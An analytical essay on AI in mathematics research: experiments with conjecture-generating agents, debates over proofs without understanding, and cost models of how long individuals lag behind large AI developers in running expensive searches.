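*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) tested whether agents propose better conjectures if they first study how earlier theorems grew out of one another. Each agent got one published paper, a budget of $7 and an hour to propose a new conjecture. Guided agents recorded what changed from each theorem to the next, such as a weaker assumption or a wider setting, while the others worked as they liked. Given a theorem about a game called Wythoff Nim, the unguided agent proposed a conjecture about the same game, while the guided agent proposed one about a family of such games.

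Three AI judges compared the two conjectures for each of 30 papers. They preferred the guided agent's in 50 of the 90 comparisons and the unguided agent's in 29. In the other 11, a judge changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the conjectures. The judges found the guided conjectures more significant but less likely to be true. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred the guided agent's conjecture for eight of them.

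With only 30 papers, the overall preference could still be due to chance. The test also compared only AI-generated conjectures, so it doesn't show how either set would compare with a good mathematician's. But it suggests that individuals can afford to propose questions this way. A developer could pay up to $70,000 for 10,000 such conjectures, but would then need a reliable way to choose among them. Kambhamettu and colleagues note that there is no clear criterion for whether a conjecture is worth pursuing.

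Models may well get better at this. Litt thinks that AI is arguably still weaker than people at asking questions and building theories, but that universities would be unwise to reorganise around that weakness, because models improve faster than universities adapt.

### What only the user knows

In product design, somebody else often has the missing knowledge. Von Hippel (1994), in *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to move to where it is needed in a usable form. Some of it is sticky because its owners can't put it into words. Swimmers stay afloat partly by not emptying their lungs completely, but most couldn't tell you that they do this. Other information is sticky because there is so much of it and nobody knows in advance which part will matter.

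One study he cites looked at 26 international technology projects in which both sides cooperated. Transferring know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of a project's total cost, with an average of 19%.

When a user and a manufacturer each have part of the knowledge needed to solve a problem, they have to pass trials back and forth. A British retail chain asked a Danish bakery for a frozen unbaked cake, meant for a kind of social gathering that Danes don't have. The bakery sent samples, the chain baked and tasted them, and the bakery adjusted the recipe. This took five rounds over three months. An AI developer could generate 10,000 recipes in that time, but the chain would still have to bake and taste them.

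Asking the customer for a full description at the start doesn't solve this. Von Hippel and a colleague studied 27 failures of machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers moved between the factory and their laboratory about twice per failure on average, and up to seven times. None of the facts they needed was hard to carry back, but they couldn't tell which ones they needed until they had tried things in the factory.

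Somebody designing a tool for their own work can have an advantage over a large search, because they can try a version, notice what is wrong and change it the same afternoon. They judge whether the tool does what they want, and they may discover what that is only by using a version that doesn't do it.

Manufacturers sometimes respond by letting users search for the solution themselves. Makers of custom chips used to design each chip and send the customer expensive prototypes. Later they put their knowledge of manufacturing into design software, so customers could do their own trial and error. Suppose such software costs $1 million to build and serves 1,000 customers, while teaching the manufacturer what each customer needs costs $10,000. The software then costs $1,000 per customer, a tenth as much as teaching the manufacturer.

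AI developers do much the same when they sell access to a general model. The model contains knowledge that millions of people can use, and each user adds what only they know. On problems of this kind, an individual using the model may do better than the developer that built it.

This argument has two limits. First, many users with valuable local knowledge are organisations rather than individuals, such as the factories in the machine study. Second, agents that can read a customer's files and watch how people work may make a lot of information less sticky than it was in 1994, though they can't learn what nobody has written down or shown them.

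Von Hippel also suggests that problem solvers prefer problems whose information is easy to transfer. A famous conjecture fits into a few lines that anybody can copy, so it is unsurprising that such conjectures are popular with AI developers. Success on them may be weak evidence of the ability to solve problems that take months to explain.

### Solutions without understanding

It has become hard to deny that AI can compete with experts at solving stated problems. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That argument predates the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and is now out of date for solving stated problems.

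In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

A proxy is something people measure because it usually goes along with what they want. Solving a famous problem was long a proxy for new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists argue that AI companies can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. Companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. Students may also lose problems that teachers chose to develop their skills.

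A proof can solve a problem without giving people an explanation they can follow. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can confirm every line, but a person reading one line per second without sleep would need more than six months to read them all.

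The medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that people learn a lot by trying to solve problems. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, took the differences between neighbours, and then did the same with the results. After three rounds every number was 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but finding the pattern himself later helped him understand the mathematics of such differences much better.

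Gowers had started with the case of cubes, not knowing that Euler had proved it more than 200 years earlier, and he still learned from working on it. So people can still learn from working on a solved problem, although fewer may bother once they know that the answer exists.

He did not sign because he thinks mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others value understanding mainly as a way to solve problems. He counts himself among those whose temperament the letter seems to treat as wrong. For someone who mainly wants the answer, the number of solved problems is a reasonable measure after all.

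### How mathematics could stall anyway

In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. He stresses that this is not a prediction, but the story starts from events that have already happened. Three groups proved the same conjecture in probability almost simultaneously, at least two of them with AI. An internal OpenAI model reproduced the Jacobian counterexample after Alpöge had posted it. Much of the computing therefore repeated work that others had already done.

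In Litt's imagined 2027, universities still reward people for papers, so the best career move is to play a "slot machine for conjectures". A researcher asks an AI agent to choose problems, solve them and check the answers, and can publish several papers a day without reading them. Mathematicians also stop discussing unfinished work, because a rival with a good model could finish it from a few hints. Several colleagues have told him that they already keep quiet for this reason.

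In this story, by 2029 the models do everything that mathematicians do now, including theory-building, but it is unclear who reads the results or how anyone trains new mathematicians. Organisations completely out-solve individuals, and people understand less and less of what the organisations have solved.

The story depends on universities continuing to reward the wrong thing, namely output. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Levent Doğan criticises the medallists for saying so little about this. He writes that universities spent decades rewarding output, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing it.

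### Does it matter who finds the answer?

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks the purpose of research is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discovery. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI, but refuse because they value the slow process of experimenting. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, keeping AI away from them does harm, and if they don't, paying people to work on them is hard to justify.

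This is a good argument against proposals to ban AI from certain problems. But the medallists' declaration doesn't ask for a ban, so the argument doesn't refute most of it. The comparison with cancer is also imperfect, because a cure helps patients who have no idea how it works, while a theorem in pure mathematics usually helps nobody until someone can use it.

Juhász answers that AI can provide readable proofs, whose techniques others can study and extend. Solved problems also lead to deeper questions. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, adds in the *Two responses* that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully digested. They could build on machine-checked results in the same way.

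AI's ability to explain its results is less certain than its ability to find them, given how hard Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof was to read. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the work of understanding the solutions to their Erdős problems has only begun.

People need time to take in even excellent explanations. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (Dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its writer about 50% more productive at mathematics, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. Coming up with ideas, reorganising the material and understanding it still take time. If understanding is the goal, an organisation with 10,000 agents has much less of an advantage, because its staff can't take in explanations 10,000 times as fast as other people.

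### Who decides what is worth solving

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, assumes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that machines can produce valid proofs at scale. He argues that people still have to decide which questions matter. They used to judge this largely by difficulty, since a hard theorem was usually considered important. Now that proofs are easy to produce, he thinks mathematicians should openly change what they value, just as appraisers could fairly lower the price of gold if somebody discovered how to make it.

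Braverman argues that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", however capable it becomes. He doesn't claim that people will always be better at proposing questions. A model could predict which questions mathematicians will like, but the prediction would be right only if mathematicians did like them.

This is clearer in public policy than in mathematics. Suppose one traffic plan saves the average commuter ten minutes a day and costs them $3 a day, while another saves four minutes and costs nothing. The first plan saves six more minutes for $3, so it is better if commuters' time is worth more than $30 an hour. A developer could simulate a million variations of both plans without learning what an hour should be worth, or whether an hour of a nurse's time should count the same as an hour of a banker's. The simulations can help people by showing how much time and money are at stake in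 each plan, but people still have to choose between them.

Mathematicians can decide which questions matter, but they may not be able to pay for the search for answers. They then have to wait for a developer, which may prefer problems that make good announcements.

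## What trials cost and how long an organisation's lead lasts

People who can't afford a search don't have to rely on a developer to run it, because AI keeps getting cheaper and they can wait. A developer's advantage depends on individuals being unable to buy the same trials. If a search costs millions of dollars, they can't buy them today, but they may be able to in a few years. How many years depends on how fast prices fall and on when individuals can use a good enough model.

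### How long until the same search costs $1,000

Let C be the cost of a search today, B the individual's budget, and g the factor by which the price of the same search falls each year. After t years the search costs C/g^t. The individual can afford it once that equals B, so

lag = log(C/B) / log(g)

Binder's estimate of $2.7 million for the Navier–Stokes run is 2,700 times a personal budget of $1,000. If the price of a given capability falls tenfold a year, an individual with that budget could afford the same capability after about 3.4 years, or about 7.2 years if the price falls threefold a year.

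The lag depends on the logarithm of the budgets, so it changes much less than they do. At $6.5 million, roughly what a customer would have paid for the same number of tokens, the lag is 3.8 years if costs fall tenfold a year and 8 years if they fall threefold. An individual who saves up $10,000 instead of $1,000 shortens the lag by one year in the tenfold case and about two in the threefold case.

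The formula covers only the cost of computing. If an expert also has to spend a week reading the results, the cost of that week's work won't fall tenfold each year, so $1,000 may never be enough.

### How fast prices are falling

The fastest fall in AI costs among recent estimates comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, and it fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

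In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, so a model with cheap tokens could still be expensive if it needed a lot of them.

Two estimates based on list prices are much lower. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. They found that the price of a given capability fell 71% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list prices of models for text and code fell only about 40% a year.

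| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall | Lag for the $2.7 million search |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score in mathematics, science or games, since 2023 | 13-fold | 3.1 years |
| Cost of reaching a score in science, mathematics or software repair, 2024 to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 3.4 to 4.9 years |
| Marketplace prices at equal capability, 2024 to 2026 | 3.4-fold | 6.4 years |
| List prices for text and code at equal capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 15 years |

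The large price falls come from tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and the small ones come from comparing prices across the models on sale. An individual planning one search would look for the cheapest model that can do it, so the larger figures are probably the better guide.

These estimates may still be too optimistic for research problems, which none of them cover. Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, and its score then rises more than its ability. Zhu found signs consistent with leakage in six of the nine benchmarks that one of the tests could examine. Leaving those six out hardly changed the models' ranking, but it roughly halved the estimated rate at which prices fell under two of three statistical methods. Zhu also couldn't establish any fall in the price of a completed task, though the data on tasks were limited.

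Prices fall mainly when new models arrive, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. In Zhu's index, two months in 2025 account for half of the total fall, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. An individual therefore waits for a cheaper model, and the length of the wait can vary.

The fall also slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines steadily between those two figures and then stays at 4.7-fold, the cost falls about 350-fold in the first two years and reaches $1,000 after another 1.3 years, for a total of 3.3 years. That is close to the 3.1 years given by a constant 13-fold fall per year, because most of the drop comes early.

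Meanwhile, the best models are becoming more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. So even if the Navier–Stokes search costs $1,000 in 2030, individuals won't necessarily have caught up, because organisations will probably be running other searches that cost millions.

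### Getting hold of the model

An individual may have to wait both for a good enough model and for a price they can afford. If prices keep falling while they wait for the model, the total wait is closer to the longer of the two than to their sum. For the Navier–Stokes search, the wait for an affordable price is probably longer. But most AI results in mathematics cost less than $1,000 to find, so an individual could already afford them and has to wait only for the model.

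That wait can be short. OpenAI's ten August results came from Astra, which it had not yet released but which had a public price by the autumn. But the developer decides when to release a model and who may use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees some benefit in a delay for models that are good at breaking into computer systems. The delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

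Open-weight models limit how long a developer can keep an ability to itself, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without their developers' permission. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on an index of general capability since January 2026. The gap was slightly smaller in October 2025.

The delay is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI itself estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity.

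*How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The longer gap is probably more relevant to open research problems, which are more like private questions because no model can have seen the answers. Both gaps are measured from a closed model's release, so the developer's full lead also includes the time it had the model before releasing it.

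When models improve quickly, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, with an index score of 51, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a good home graphics card. Most individuals would have to pay a company to run it. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models within a year.

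In a recent result, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases after the browser's makers had published the fixes but before they had sent them to users. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly $1,000 each, which is within a personal budget.

Subscriptions are another way to get more for $1,000, although they limit how fast anyone can use a model. At the rate that Gusev and Bernal Neira achieved, $1,000 buys about $19,000 worth of usage over five weeks. For a search worth $6.5 million at public prices, this cuts the lag from 3.8 years to about 2.5 if prices fall tenfold a year. The search would then take five weeks instead of 88 hours. This assumes that developers keep selling subscriptions so far below their usual prices.

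### The case for convergence

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones, however much the leading developers spend. They compare how much developers spend on training, so their argument concerns the model advantage.

They measure a model by its training loss, which shows how badly it predicts the next token of a text. The loss falls as the computing used for training, C, goes up, but more and more slowly:

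loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing gets the loss below 1.7, because text is never completely predictable.

They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 for training. Every year, hardware does 1.4 times as much per dollar and better algorithms make computing 2.8 times as effective, which helps both developers equally. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Their formulas give these results:

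| Years after the start | Leader's training budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps spending more, because the leader's loss is already close to the minimum while the meek developer's can still fall. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the advantage peaks after about ten years, but it still eventually shrinks.

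Most individuals rent a model instead of training one, and for them the gap closes faster. The paper assumes that the size of model a person can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year. Eventually the individual can run the best model, and the gap in model quality disappears.

The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer over time to the best model at any price. But when the researchers compared models by size, a rough guide to the computing used to train them, the gap looked constant or even growing.

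### Small differences on long problems

An advantage of 0.03 in loss, though small, may matter on a hard problem. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little ordinary text involves mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a model can therefore learn the rules of arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn from their own output or by trial and error, as well as from human text.

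Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT, that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. They assume that everyone's effective computing grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of right answers, the gap eventually closes. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if ability grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective computing, provided the growth is reasonably smooth. When C goes from 10^20 to 10^30, log log C rises only from 3.8 to 4.2.

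The length of task that a model can finish has no obvious limit. Suppose one model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time and another gets it right 99.9% of the time. On single steps they differ by less than one percentage point, but on long arguments they differ enormously:

| Steps in the argument | Success rate at 99% per step | Success rate at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
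| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 5,000 | less than one in a billion trillion | 0.7% |

An individual with the weaker model could make up for the difference on the 500-step argument by running about 90 times as many trials, but no budget would be enough for the 5,000-step argument.

With a verifier that checks each step, the weaker model could retry a wrong step at once instead of starting again, and would need only about 1% more attempts than the better model. This may be a reason to expect cheap models to do relatively well at proofs that people can split into short steps and check in Lean. The verifier doesn't help a model find the right steps in the first place.

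Fogelson and colleagues also apply their argument to inference compute. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the gap on a fixed set of problems eventually closes, even if the organisation's budget for trials grows faster than the individual's. But they leave open what happens when an organisation uses its extra computing to work on more problems, as OpenAI did when it posed about 4,000 of them.

### Budgets that keep growing

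The lag of 3.4 years applies if an organisation keeps its spending on a search at $2.7 million. If organisations run ever larger searches, the lag for each new search gets longer.

Large AI developers could afford $2.7 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.7 million every 36 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

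If the largest search grows fourfold a year and personal budgets stay fixed, individuals' lag grows by 0.6 years every year when prices fall tenfold a year, and by about 1.3 years when they fall threefold. This is consistent with the Meek Models argument, because individuals can have a model almost as good as the best and still fall further behind in the number of trials they can run.

Searches may not grow that quickly. Developers also need their computing power to train models and serve customers, and the gains from extra trials diminish, so a search four times as large may solve few additional problems.

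### When only the first answer counts

A three-year lag may be acceptable to someone who only wants the answer, but it's a serious problem if the first person to find it takes the whole reward.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the developer whose model performs best. The leader can win it every time, even if its advantage has shrunk to almost nothing. Rewards can therefore stay unequal while developers' models become similar in ability.

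Patents can turn a short lead into a long one. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within 12 weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals. But a patent usually lasts 20 years. If a developer uses a 12-week lead to find and patent a new chemical process, an individual who could have found it three years later for $1,000 would need a licence to use it commercially for the next 17 years.

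Published mathematics is different, because anyone can use a theorem as soon as it appears. Somebody who would have proved it three years later loses the credit and perhaps a prize, but gets the result sooner and for free. The prize money may not matter much to the organisation. Even on the lowest estimate, the Navier–Stokes run cost well over twice the $1 million prize, so OpenAI presumably valued the publicity or what it learned about its model.

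### Problems that organisations leave alone

A developer that runs a search gives up whatever else it could have done with the same chips, and this opportunity cost is high when computing is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If a developer can sell every token it produces, using 130 billion of them on one problem could cost it up to $6.5 million in sales at Astra's public price.

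A search is worth running only if the value of a solution, multiplied by the chance of finding one, exceeds the cost. Suppose a search costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of success. A developer will run it only if it values a solution at more than $500,000. If a solution is worth $20,000, and only to a few specialists, nobody should run the search until it costs less than $2,000. With prices falling tenfold a year, that takes about 1.4 years. The specialists have to wait, but no organisation finds a solution during that time either.

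However, falling prices make obscure problems affordable for developers too. At $100 to $1,000 per result, OpenAI could try thousands of problems without thinking much about the value of each. Developers are more likely to leave problems that are hard to explain, or whose answers are hard to check, to the people who care about them.

Organisations may also leave important questions unstudied. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic teams had become less common in AI research that needs a lot of computing. They worried that universities would do less to examine the largest models critically. The position paper *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* (2026) argues that, across the field, the concentration of computing in a few laboratories and regions affects which questions researchers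 ask and which results others can reproduce. It adds that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits won't solve the problem on their own.

One reason may be that prices fall for organisations too, so they can spend what they save on something new.

### Pooling money and machines

Individuals can shorten the wait by combining their budgets. If N people each contribute the same amount, the lag falls by log(N)/log(g) years, where g is the factor by which prices fall each year. A hundred people with $1,000 each save two years if prices fall tenfold a year and about four if they fall threefold. A group of 2,700, each contributing $1,000, could pay for the Navier–Stokes search immediately if somebody let them use the model. Pooling helps most when prices fall slowly, because when they fall quickly a group can get much the same benefit by waiting.

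Universities and public computing programmes pool larger sums, but they usually divide the money among many projects. A $50 million programme that supports 500 projects gives each one $100,000, which is 1/27 of the cost of the Navier–Stokes run. The full $50 million would pay for 18 runs of that size, but a committee would have to choose 18 problems and turn down almost all applicants.

Pooling through universities can also leave some people out. In *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026), an anonymous writer at Proofs and Prompts hopes that AI will help mathematicians who have no famous adviser or well-connected colleagues, because it can explain an unfamiliar paper at any hour. But the writer warns that better-funded groups could use more powerful systems to extend their lead.

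In open collaborations, people contribute their own machines or time. Since 1996, volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search have used their computers to test whether enormous numbers are prime, and they have repeatedly found a new largest known prime. Their search is easy to divide because each computer can test a different number without waiting for the others. AI agents that exchange millions of messages are much harder to spread over home computers, especially if the model doesn't fit on any of them. Volunteers can still help in other ways, such as writing problem statements in Lean or recording which approaches have failed.

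Prize contests bring in many people without a shared budget, since the sponsor pays only for success and the entrants pay for their own trials. But an organisation can enter too, and with more trials it's more likely to win. A limit on computing removes that advantage, as in the second round of First Proof, where every system had 24 hours. The position paper on compute inequality similarly proposes separate benchmark tracks for AI research entries that use little computing.

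There is little direct evidence that pooling closes the gap. The closest evidence comes from the academic systems in First Proof, which university teams built on public models, paying more than most individuals would. In the third round, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra did with one call per problem, but an individual could have paid for either approach. To test whether pooling works for the most expensive problems, somebody would have to give a group of universities a few million dollars' worth of a public model's use and let them try a famous problem.
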